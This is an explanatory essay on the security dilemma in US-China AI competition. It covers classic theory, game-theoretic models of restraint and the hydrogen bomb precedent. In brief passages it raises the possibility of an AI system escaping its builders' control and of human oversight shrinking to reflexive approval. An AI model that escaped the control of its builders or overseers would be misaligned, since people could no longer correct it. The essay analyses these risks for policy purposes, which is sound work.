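# The security dilemma and AI competition between the United States and China

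## What the security dilemma is and why it is applied to AI

In the study of international politics, a security dilemma is a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. The others respond in kind, and all of them can end up worse off even though none wanted to attack. Political theorists worked out the idea at the start of the Cold War. Since the late 2010s, writers in the United States and China have applied it to the two countries' competition over artificial intelligence (AI).

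The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before World War I is a standard example of the security dilemma. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. The American political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that such a navy also threatened any country with a coast to raid, trade to cut off or colonies to isolate. Germany had all of these, and it began to build a powerful fleet of its own. British ministers believed the new ships were meant for use against Britain. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Grey overlooked Britain's ability to seize German colonies and shipping in any quarrel, which the Germans knew well. Both countries kept building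 ships at great expense, and neither felt safer. The example is not a pure one, because Germany did intend to use its navy as an instrument against Britain, and Jervis therefore calls the British view "half correct".

### Herz, Butterfield and Jervis

John Herz, who coined the term, wrote *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) when the world was newly divided between two nuclear-armed camps, but he argued that the underlying problem was as old as human society. Groups live side by side with no authority above them, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Each group therefore worries that another will attack, dominate or annihilate it, and acquires more power to escape the power of others. That makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst. This can happen even if no group is aggressive, and it has no natural stopping point because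 no group can ever feel entirely secure among competitors. Herz called the process a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation".

The British historian Herbert Butterfield arrived at much the same idea in his 1951 book *History and Human Relations*, but he attributed the problem to psychology. In his account, a government knows that its own intentions are peaceful but cannot fully appreciate the fear its actions cause on the other side, so it sees no good explanation for the other side's hostility except malice. Butterfield called this predicament the "irreducible dilemma" (quoted in Booth and Wheeler, *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, 2008). According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article about Herz, Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats would overcome their mutual suspicion.

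If the logic is so relentless, Jervis asked, "why are we not all dead?" Neither of the earlier accounts had answered this well. He argued that the dilemma is much worse in some circumstances than in others, and that a good deal depends on how badly a state would suffer if it trusted a rival and the rival took advantage. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions and still have time to respond. Austria had strong powers on its borders and feared that revolutions abroad would spread, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. Both states wanted to keep what they had, but Austria could protect itself only by threatening others.

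The political scientist Shiping Tang has compared the three accounts point by point. The table gives the main lines of the comparison.

| | Butterfield | Herz | Jervis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy is the ultimate source | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertainty about others' intentions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual fear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No malign intentions | Yes, but inconsistently | Yes | Yes |
| Competition for power | Not explicitly | Yes | Yes |
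| Tragic results that nobody intended | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What makes it milder or worse | Psychological factors only | Little emphasis | Material and psychological factors |
| Universal or conditional | Universal | Conditional | Conditional |
| Cause of all wars | Yes | No | No |

In all three accounts, the dilemma involves fear, uncertainty and no wish to do harm, though Butterfield wavers on the last point. They disagree about its source. Butterfield traced it to fear and a universal human capacity for evil, which no treaty can remove. If Jervis is right that weapons, geography and beliefs all affect how severe it is, governments have some means of reducing it. Butterfield's claim that the dilemma lies behind every war is also hard to sustain. The usual counterexample is World War II, since Nazi Germany was not arming out of a misunderstanding.

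### What makes it a dilemma

People often use "security dilemma" loosely for any tense relationship between powerful states. Booth and Wheeler use it more strictly, for a problem leaders face when they observe a rival's military preparations. Leaders must first interpret whether the preparations are for protection or for changing the existing order by force, and then either match them or offer reassurance. It is a dilemma because both responses carry a serious risk. Confronting a peaceful rival creates hostility where there was none, while trusting a hostile one exposes the state to coercion.

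The interpretation is difficult partly because weapons rarely have a single use. The administration of George W. Bush presented missile defences as protection against a limited attack by countries such as Iran or North Korea. Russian and Chinese planners noticed that the same defences would also help a country that had launched a nuclear first strike to stop the few missiles fired in return. Interpretation is also difficult because of what philosophers call the problem of other minds. Nobody in one government can know for certain what members of another intend, and governments go to great lengths to keep their plans secret. Even a government that judged another's current leaders correctly would know little about what their successors will intend.

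The dilemma disappears once a government correctly concludes that its rival means to attack. Booth and Wheeler call that situation a strategic challenge. In the mid-1930s, British leaders faced a security dilemma over German rearmament because they were unsure what the new Nazi regime wanted. By the end of the decade, they had concluded that it meant to attack, and they had to decide how to resist.

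Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, described what one would expect to find if two states were in a security dilemma. Both would be preoccupied with defending themselves. They would regret the conflict and be open to ways of reducing it, but worry that the adversary would take reasonableness for weakness. They would pass up chances to expand unless they thought their safety depended on taking them. Fear of exploitation would be the main obstacle to settling disputes, more than the disputes themselves. Jervis doubted that behaviour alone could show whether a conflict was a security dilemma, since hope of gain and fear of loss can produce identical actions. Historians also need archival evidence, and they disagree even when they have it.

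The Cuban missile crisis shows how hard it can be to tell whether a state is acting from fear or aggression, because the answer can depend on how far back one traces its reasons. At first the crisis looks like a product of mutual fear, with the Soviet Union worried about Cuba's safety and its own. Later scholarship indicated that Nikita Khrushchev also wanted the missiles in order to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin, an offensive aim. But his reasons for caring about Berlin were largely defensive, since he wanted to keep West Germany from having nuclear weapons and to prop up the East German regime.

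Jervis also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in exchange for safety but cannot get that safety. Its causes include changes in technology and fear that the other side's relative power is growing dangerously. Better communication would not help much, because the two sides already understand each other well enough. This version is relevant to AI because the technology changes from month to month.

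### Two diagnoses and two remedies

A government facing a rival that looks hostile has to decide whether that rival is a security-seeking state, which wants to keep what it has and would not attack if it felt safe, or a greedy state, which wants to gain at others' expense even when it is safe. Few states are perfectly content, and most would take an easy gain, so Jervis distinguishes them by how much loss and danger they will accept to change their position. Nazi Germany, for example, was willing to risk its own survival to do so.

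The spiral model assumes that the rival seeks security. Conflict grows from mutual fear, so threats make it worse and reassurance can ease it. The deterrence model assumes that the rival is greedy, so concessions invite more demands and firmness prevents them. The models imply opposite policies, and applying the wrong one does harm.

The Cold War offers evidence for both the deterrence model and the spiral model. In 1946 Maxim Litvinov, a senior Soviet diplomat, privately told an American correspondent that the Soviet government would answer Western concessions with further demands, which fits the deterrence model. In 1957 Khrushchev told a closed party meeting that the Soviet Union's own short-sighted policies had driven Turkey and Iran to side with the United States and Britain, which fits the spiral model better. The Korean War is harder to classify. Western leaders in 1950 saw the North's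 invasion as proof that Stalin would run high risks to expand. It now seems that Stalin approved the attack only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist. He was therefore opportunistic but less reckless than they thought, and a clearer American commitment might have stopped him.

Some states are so insecure that no reasonable concession will calm them. Henry Kissinger thought this was true of revolutionary regimes. If so, a government could be right that a rival is acting out of fear, as the spiral model holds, and still be wrong to try to reassure it with concessions.

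### Can states escape it?

Realism is the school of thought that treats international politics as a contest among states that must look after themselves. Its two main branches disagree about whether the security dilemma can ease.

Defensive realists, among them Kenneth Waltz and Charles Glaser, hold that states mainly want to survive and that competition is often a poor way to do so. Anarchy is constant, but the danger it creates varies. Where defence is easier than attack and others can tell defensive measures from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. It can also show that its intentions are peaceful without much risk to itself.

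Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer reply that no state can be sure of another's intentions, and that a state that wants to survive should therefore gather as much power as it can. On this view, the world is "condemned to perpetual great power competition". They also distrust the idea that defence can have an advantage, arguing that most weapons can be used for both attack and defence, and that leaders of the same period have disagreed about which side had the upper hand.

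According to the political scientist Barry Posen, whom Booth and Wheeler quote, states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". Taken literally, this pessimistic rule would require every state to arm against every other state capable of harming it, which states such as Britain after 1815 have not done. The pessimists' argument is stronger when mistakes are fatal and there is no time to correct them, because a small chance of disaster can then outweigh a large chance of peace. Much of the argument over AI is about whether falling behind would be a mistake of that kind.

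Alexander Wendt rejects the terms of the debate. He argues that security dilemmas come from shared expectations, which distrustful states build up as they deal with one another and can therefore unlearn. Glaser replies that Wendt is describing a different problem. For Jervis and his followers, the dilemma comes from material facts, such as geography and the available weapons, that states face before they have formed any opinion of each other.

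### Arms races and rivalry

Security dilemmas and arms races are different, although one often leads to the other. In an arms race, two or more states build up weapons against each other. They may do so out of fear, but a race can also start because one state is planning a conquest and its intended victim is trying to keep up. A security dilemma can arise without a race in weapons. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) includes military alerts and new alliances among the measures that set it off. Jervis adds the search for buffer zones and secure supplies of raw materials, which was part of the reason for Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before World War II. Whether the AI competition counts as an arms race is disputed.

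Rivalry is an even broader category. Two states can compete for markets, prestige or influence because they want things that they cannot both have. A rough test is whether the conflict would continue if each government could read the other's secret files. Much of the conflict in a security dilemma could then be avoided, as Jervis argues, but a real clash of aims would remain. American and Chinese companies would still compete for customers even if their governments trusted each other completely, so the security dilemma can explain at most part of the rivalry between the two countries.

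### How the idea came to AI

*Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) was an early application of the concept to AI. Chris Meserole, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, observed that most writing on AI and national security dealt with autonomous weapons and paid little attention to relations between great powers. The essay's central claim is that new military technology worsens the dilemma by adding two kinds of uncertainty.

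One form of uncertainty concerns how a rival will use the technology. In the 1930s every major power knew roughly what aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but nobody knew how armies would combine them until Germany overran Poland and France. AI's uses are harder to anticipate because armed forces build it into tanks, submarines, command centres and supply systems, and a rival may find a combination that others have missed. The other form concerns how powerful the technology will become. Meserole thought short-run forecasts of AI were fairly reliable but long-run ones were not, which left open the possibility that a rival would gain an insurmountable military edge.

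Meserole considered three policies. Full cooperation, with open trade in commercial AI and joint monitoring of military uses, would require more trust than the two countries had. Full competition, with strict export controls on both sides, would be ruinously expensive and would worsen the dilemma, because trade helps each side learn what the other can do. The third policy, which Meserole called the "least worst option", combined fairly free trade in AI applications with tight controls on the hardware needed to make them and official channels for sharing information.

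In the essay, Meserole expected quantum computers and brain-inspired chips to matter a great deal, but advances since then have come mainly from training large models on conventional AI chips. Meserole also treats AI as a component of weapons and does not consider that a system might escape the control of the country that built it. The essay's account of uncertainty remains sound, as does its warning that cutting trade also reduces knowledge.

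Seven years later, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made the case more systematically in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025). Xiao drew four conditions from Herz and argued that US-China competition over AI has many features of a security dilemma.

The first condition is anarchy. Xiao notes that no binding international treaty governs AI and that no institution has universal authority over it. The second is mutual suspicion. American officials grew wary of China's industrial plan "Made in China 2025", its overseas Belt and Road projects and its investment in high technology. The US government responded by screening investments, tightening export controls and putting Chinese firms on a trade blacklist, and it wrote of winning the race in its AI Action Plan. Xiao writes that China saw these measures as attempts to contain its AI development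 and preserve American dominance. The third condition is that states compete in the name of self-protection. Xiao points to a worldwide turn towards protectionism and security-minded economic policy. The fourth is that everyone ends up less safe. Here Xiao cites two surveys of public and expert opinion on security, and warns of fiercer competition and a possible loss of control over the technology.

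The second condition is the most convincing because it shows each government interpreting the other's self-protection as a threat. The others need more support. An AI treaty would not end anarchy in Herz's sense, because there would still be no authority above the two states to enforce it. Most of the evidence for the third condition, including the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, is not about AI, and a general feeling of insecurity does not show that AI competition caused it.

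Another problem is that the four conditions include fear and uncertainty but do not require that neither side wants to gain at the other's expense. Tang's comparison finds that requirement in all three founding accounts, and without it the deterrence model would fit equally well. Jervis remarked that a security dilemma is an attractive diagnosis because it is a "no fault" argument, which blames neither side. The diagnosis may still be right, but its appeal is a reason to ask for evidence about motives, which the four conditions do not supply.

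### Where the two countries stand

In a security dilemma, much depends on what each side believes about the other's strength. As of December 2026, the United States is ahead in AI, but the size of its lead varies greatly with how it is measured.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a widely used index of model ability. On 8 December, the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu reported in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) that the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, ranked twelfth with 47. Chinese developers had also lost much of their price advantage. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at about a dollar per task, while the Chinese model GLM-5.4 scored 42 at about five dollars.

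In January the gap between the two countries' best models was 4 points, but a jump from 4 to 18 overstates the change because Artificial Analysis has since revised its test to give more weight to unpublished questions and to complex tasks in which a model works as an agent. In October, on the older version, Artificial Analysis's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page gave that Chinese model 55 points, and *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) put the leader at the time, Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Part of the apparent widening therefore comes from the harder test. The most recent widening is harder to attribute to the revision. By Huxiu's account, the top American score rose by 7 points in a little over a month and the top Chinese score by 1, increasing the gap from 12 to 18.

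The state-owned newspaper China Daily had given a very different account in October, reporting in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the performance gap was about 3 percent, the lowest on record.

Lags measured in time are easier to interpret. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked at models whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are free to download. The leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot, was level on 3 December with an American model released 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows every day until a better Chinese model appears. The lag is longer on hacking tasks. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported December tests suggesting that its July estimate had broadly held.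 That estimate put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, said the lag could be as long as nine months, and blamed export controls, the state of China's own chip industry and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

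The two industries also differ in structure. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading companies with a changing group of dozens in China. An American official who wanted warning of a sudden Chinese advance would have to watch many firms at once.

The United States has its largest advantage in chips. Huxiu reports an estimate that a leading American lab has computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as the Chinese developer DeepSeek. More computing power allows larger training runs, more experiments and, increasingly, the use of AI systems that do research themselves. According to the same article, the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its own Claude models has risen from under 1 percent to 26 percent.

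The model rankings cover only systems that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Neither government can therefore judge the other's true position from a public leaderboard.

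## How fear can lead both sides to adopt what neither wants

Two states can both adopt a technology that each would have preferred neither to adopt. Military command is a possible example. AI systems can sift incoming data faster than officers can, which tempts commanders to rely on automated judgements. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) still recommends bringing AI into command carefully, but warns that human control could be reduced to reflexively clicking "accept, accept, accept" when events move too fast for people to check the AI's judgements.

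Suppose two rival governments both prefer to keep such decisions slow enough for officers to make them. Whether they succeed depends on what each expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes this reasoning exact.

### A game that trust can solve

Each government must either restrain itself by leaving officers in charge or adopt the faster system, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers in the table show how good each result is for one state, counting everything it cares about. The other state's numbers are the same with the roles reversed.

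| Result for one state | Starting case | Restraining alone is worse | Adopting alone is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It adopts alone | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both adopt | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Restraint pays if the chance that the other restrains is above | 2/3 | 8/9 | Never pays |

In the starting case, the state likes joint restraint best. Adopting alone is slightly worse, because the state gains a military edge but its own officers cannot supervise the system. Joint adoption is worse still, because the edge disappears and the officers still cannot supervise the system. Restraining alone is worst, because a faster rival could gain the advantage in any crisis.

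Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. Hunters who surround a stag will all eat well if everyone stays in place. If one runs off after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers venison, but one who expects the others to leave does better to chase a rabbit too. In the same way, a state that is certain what its rival will do does best by doing the same. If the rival restrains itself, the state scores 4 by restraining and 3 by adopting. If the rival adopts, it scores 2 by adopting and 0 by restraining.

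Real governments cannot be certain whether a rival will show restraint or adopt. Let p be one state's estimate of the probability that the other will show restraint. Restraint brings 4 if the other state also shows restraint and 0 if it adopts, an average of 4p. Adopting brings 3 if the other state shows restraint and 2 if it adopts, an average of 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only when 4p is more than 2 + p, so p must be above 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to show restraint will therefore adopt, even though it prefers joint restraint to every other outcome.

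Now suppose that a state left behind would risk conquest, which lowers the payoff of restraining alone to −6. Restraining is then worth 4p − 6(1 − p), or 10p − 6, on average, while adopting is still worth 2 + p. Restraining is the better choice only if p is above 8/9, or about 89 percent. A government that is 85 percent confident that its rival will restrain would therefore restrain in the starting case but adopt in this one. The payoffs of joint restraint and of adopting alone are unchanged, so the government switches only because it has more to fear from being exploited.

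The general rule is that restraint pays when

p > L / (L + G)

where L is what a state saves by adopting if its rival adopts, and G is what it gains by restraining if its rival restrains. In the examples G is 1, while L rises from 2 to 8. If L were 98, the government would need to be 99 percent sure. Posen's rule of assuming the worst fits the extreme case, in which L is so large that no realistic degree of confidence is enough.

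In 1978, Jervis used these games to ask when states cooperate. He compared a highly vulnerable state to a hunter who will starve without a meal that day. That hunter will probably take the rabbit even if he likes venison and trusts the others. Leaders act on how bad a loss feels to them, and two governments can feel the same loss differently. After World War I, France saw Germany as more of a threat than Britain did and was willing to give up more for safety. In the terms used here, the French had a lower p and a higher L, and they kept a larger army.

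It is hard to raise p because the rival is making the same calculation. Even if one government knows for certain that the other ranks joint restraint first, it cannot relax, because the other will hold back only if it is confident enough of restraint in return, and it may not be. Voicing this doubt makes matters worse. As Jervis pointed out, a hunter who voices suspicion gives the others a reason to expect that hunter to leave, which makes them more likely to leave too.

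### A game that trust cannot solve

The result changes if the payoff of restraining alone returns to 0 and the payoff of adopting alone rises to 5, perhaps because the faster system would now bring large gains at the rival's expense. Adopting then yields 5 rather than 4 if the other state restrains, and 2 rather than 0 if it adopts. Each state therefore does better by adopting, whatever the value of p. Both adopt and get 2, although both would have got 4 if they had restrained.

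This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, as Oye (1985) tells it in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the police hold two suspects whom they can convict only of a minor offence unless one of them talks. If only one talks, he goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. Whatever the other does, each is better off talking, so both talk and serve longer than if both had stayed silent.

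The two games need different remedies. In a stag hunt, trust is enough, because neither government wants to break a promise that the other is keeping. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust alone does not help and may hurt, since a government that is sure of its rival's restraint can get 5 by adopting. Preventing adoption requires punishing it or otherwise changing its payoff. A guaranteed penalty of 2 for adopting alone, such as sanctions by third countries, would cut that payoff from 5 to 3 and turn the game back into a stag hunt. Under anarchy, however, only the rival or other states can impose the penalty.

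Both games assume that each side prefers joint restraint to joint adoption. Oye relays a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that analysts make this assumption too readily. When two states are in conflict, the more likely explanation may be what game theorists call deadlock, in which at least one state prefers joint adoption. Joint restraint would then not benefit both sides, and neither trust nor a better treaty would change that. The games cannot be used to determine whether the American and Chinese governments would prefer joint restraint, which depends on their motives.

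Governments may also fail to consider joint restraint. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if Russia alone built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum recommended building and did not mention the possibility that neither country would build, the outcome marked 4 in the table.

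### Making restraint more likely

Jervis argued that cooperation becomes more likely when the payoff of cooperating rises, the payoff of defecting falls, or each side comes to expect cooperation from the other. In the starting case, raising the value of joint restraint from 4 to 5 lowers the required level of trust from 2/3 to 1/2. A one-point change has the same effect if it lowers the value of adopting alone, lowers the value of joint adoption, or raises the value of restraining alone.

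Jervis put the most weight on one of these changes, making it less dangerous for a state to show restraint when its rival does not. A state that can survive a rival's cheating can safely wait, as Britain could after 1815. Opponents of a crash American programme to build the hydrogen bomb reasoned this way, while its supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

A state can even benefit from protecting its rival. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both superpowers would benefit if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack, because a less vulnerable Soviet Union would have less reason to act out of fear. But a state that protects its rival gives up some of its power to coerce, and the rival may rely on its new safety to commit hostile acts. Oye found a similar drawback when a state limits its own gains from cheating. For example, stationing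 troops on an ally's frontier reassures the ally that help will come, but also gives the ally a chance to exploit the state that sent them.

Making joint adoption worse for both sides can also backfire. If its payoff in the prisoner's dilemma falls from 2 to −1, below the 0 for restraining alone, a state that expects its rival to adopt does better to restrain itself. Each state therefore has an incentive to convince the other that it will adopt no matter what, so that the other backs down. This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which drivers speed towards each other to see who swerves. The shared danger gives both sides a reason to avoid joint adoption, but a reckless government can also use that danger as leverage.

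Inspection raises trust more directly. Even perfect inspection could not guarantee that a rival won't turn aggressive later, but it would settle immediate worries and give warning of trouble. Jervis also recommended breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones. If two states agree to give up a system in ten equal steps and only one takes the first step, that state loses about a tenth of what it would have lost in a single exchange, and it can stop there.

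None of this will occur to leaders who, as Butterfield described, cannot see the fear they cause. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told a Senate hearing that the treaty founding NATO was aimed solely at armed aggression. He applied the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues to any country that felt threatened by the treaty. A government that thinks this way will see no point in offering reassurance, and will lower its estimate of p whenever its rival complains.

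### Repeated play and the round that could be final

States usually deal with each other repeatedly, which can make restraint rational even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state restrains until the other adopts, and adopts in every round after that. A state that adopts first gets 5 instead of 4 in that round, a gain of 1, but gets 2 instead of 4 in each later round, a loss of 2. If w is the chance, after any round, that there will be another, the expected number of later rounds is w/(1 − w). The expected loss therefore exceeds the gain, making restraint the better choice, when w is above 1/3.

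The result depends on several conditions that Oye sets out. Each state must be able to tell whether the other has cooperated, and to respond in kind. Treaties can leave unclear what counts as a violation, and governments can hide violations. Unreleased AI models make detection harder. Responding in kind can also be difficult at home, since arms makers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when a rival has cancelled its own. Leaders must also care about later rounds, which a leader in a final term may not.

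Mutual restraint would collapse if both sides knew which round was the last. Neither would have a reason to show restraint in that round, so neither would have one in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Oye thought this mattered little in practice because governments rarely know which round will be the last.

A more serious difficulty arises when one side's move can end the game. Oye gives the example of a surprise attack when attack is easier than defence. Such an attack changes the options and payoffs in every later round, so the decision looks much more like a one-time choice. By contrast, if one state raises its military budget this year, its rival can respond next year.

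This protection weakens quickly as the chance of a permanent advantage rises. Suppose there is an even chance that a state which adopts alone will keep its advantage for good, receiving 5 in every later round while the other is stuck at 0. Restraint is then the better choice only if the chance of another round is above 2/3, rather than 1/3. Once the chance of a permanent advantage reaches 2/3, restraint is no longer the better choice, however likely another round is. A longer future may then strengthen the case for adopting, because the winner has more time to benefit. It also gives a state that only wants safety more to fear from restraining alone. How far this applies to AI depends on whether one country could gain a lead that the other could never reverse.

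Even states that expect to keep dealing with each other may be unable to disarm very far. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two states that repeatedly decide how much to arm and whether to attack. They can cooperate by limiting their arms, but only until they reach what Fearon calls a "war constraint", the point beyond which lower arms on both sides make a sudden attack too tempting. A partial limit on arms may therefore be the best agreement the two can sustain, and its modest terms would not prove bad faith.

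### How competition selects technologies

The games describe one decision by two states. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, applied similar reasoning to long-run history in a 2015 article on who, if anyone, controls technological change. Critics had objected to theories in which technology seemed to have a will of its own, since only people make decisions. Dafoe wanted to explain how lasting trends could still arise without anyone choosing them.

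The argument accepts, as its critics do, that a group can use a new technology as it likes or ignore it. But if another group uses the technology to gain wealth or military strength, everyone else must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group. In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Dafoe replied to the saying that technology merely opens a door by arguing that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

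Defeats can be rare because leaders try to foresee them. Dafoe compares this to aircraft design, in which engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building one plane after another to see which ones crash. Governments likewise imagine what would happen if they fell behind, and adopt what they think they need to keep up before a rival defeats them. This is the calculation in the games above. Selection can also work without foresight, since a state that ignores its rivals will still lose ground to them.

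Nothing in the process favours technologies that make people better off. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which is about the danger that people will gradually lose influence to AI, draws on Dafoe's article and a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues. MacInnes and colleagues argued that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people, and that a seemingly helpful invention can reduce well-being if it makes unequal kinds of state more competitive.

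Statistical evidence supports the claim that rivalry speeds adoption. *Technological Change and the International System* covers two hundred years and finds that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread more evenly among states. Changes in the distribution of power came before changes in adoption, and government policies to promote adoption were related to worries about growing competition. This fits Dafoe's account of leaders who act in anticipation. But the finding is about how fast technologies spread in general, and competition would speed the spread of useful inventions too, so it does not establish that rivals adopt technologies they would all rather avoid.

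Dafoe thinks the argument works best on a large scale and over long periods. Historians who study a single invention tend to find people making real choices among competing designs, while those who study centuries tend to find patterns that no individual could have changed, and Dafoe thinks both can be right. The technology must also give its users a real advantage, and rivals must be able to use that advantage. Japan could do without firearms for roughly two centuries because the sea protected it, until American steamships arrived in 1853. Dafoe also told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a good deal in modern times, although a warning about falling behind an adversary can still push a government to reform.

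These limits make the argument a poor guide to any particular decade. Japan held off for two centuries, which was many generations. A theory about what competition will eventually select does not settle whether two governments can hold off for ten years, which may be long enough to make a technology safer or to negotiate over it.

Critics also object that the argument makes choices seem inevitable. Someone who builds a harmful technology can claim to have had no alternative, and citizens who believe the claim will not try to stop it. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars of technology have long recognised that determinism tends to be antidemocratic, and that some have begun to study how people come to believe a technology is unavoidable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that institutions and organised groups both advance technologies and hold them back. After the Manhattan Project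 produced the atomic bomb, for example, business and government invested heavily in research with military potential. Some of the pressure that Dafoe describes as external may therefore come from interests within each country that profit from the competition.

Dafoe replies that reformers need an accurate idea of the obstacles they face, or they will waste their effort where the system fully counteracts it. This is a fair answer if the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which states adopt regardless of what they expect of each other and a fatalistic speech changes nothing. In a stag hunt, joint restraint and joint adoption are both stable, and expectations determine which one occurs, so such a speech can do harm. Officials who keep repeating that the other side will adopt anyway lower their own government's estimate of p, and their rival's too if it is listening. If the estimate falls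 below the threshold, both sides will adopt, and the officials will appear to have been right.

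## Harmful technologies that rivals adopted or gave up

During the Cold War, the United States twice debated whether to give up a weapon that some of its own advisers found abhorrent. It built the hydrogen bomb, as did the Soviet Union, but it abandoned biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, which later joined a treaty banning them and secretly kept making them. Each outcome depended on what leaders knew of the harm, what they believed about the rival, what the rival was actually doing, and whether they had a workable way to hold back. American and Chinese forces now face a similar choice over weapons that select their own targets.

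### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1955

President Harry Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Less than two weeks later Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called for an intensive effort to build "the Super", a bomb that would get its energy from fusing hydrogen as well as splitting heavier atoms. The commission asked its scientific advisers whether to pursue it. Their chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

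The General Advisory Committee (1949) expected the hydrogen bomb to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs, with no upper limit except what a plane or ship could carry. It foresaw no peaceful use for the device, and it gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of success within five years. No member at the meeting supported a high-priority programme. Six, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not building the bomb, which they thought might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that American work on it would not deter the Soviet Union, and that if the Soviets ever used such a bomb, the United States could retaliate with its existing stockpile to comparable effect.

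In a separate opinion, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to tell the world that starting to develop it would be wrong. They also proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge against it, which they thought could work without inspectors because other countries would probably detect any test.

The same report recommended studying how to produce more nuclear material, stepping up work on battlefield atomic weapons, and continuing work on "boosted" bombs, which use a little fusion to make an atomic bomb more efficient. The committee could recommend restraint on the hydrogen bomb partly because it expected the United States to remain heavily armed without it.

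Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. Truman's final meeting with his advisers lasted seven minutes. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice.

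Truman asked about Soviet ability but not about how the Soviet Union would respond if the United States proposed that both hold back. A leader who reasons this way in effect sets p, the estimated chance that the rival will restrain itself, to zero, which rules out restraint even in a stag hunt.

The Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb. According to *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996), a history by Goncharov, a veteran of the Soviet weapons laboratory, intelligence about American research began to arrive in 1945, and a team of Soviet theorists started work on the problem in June 1946. In March 1948 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet agent a detailed description of an American design. Soviet leaders took it as direct evidence that the Americans might soon make major advances, and on 10 June 1948, almost twenty months before Truman's decision, the government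 gave the hydrogen bomb official status. The American work that alarmed Moscow was still largely theoretical, and Fuchs had said in 1947 that he did not know whether anyone in the United States had begun to build the weapon.

American steps then sped up the Soviet programme, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* (1996). The committee in charge met within four days of Truman's directive, and on 26 February 1950 the government ordered a bomb equal to a million tons of TNT. The first large American test took place in November 1952, and a month later the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria told the scientists to "marshal every effort". Another American test in March 1954 convinced Soviet physicists that an efficient design existed. They had found the principle behind it by April and tested a bomb based on it in November 1955.

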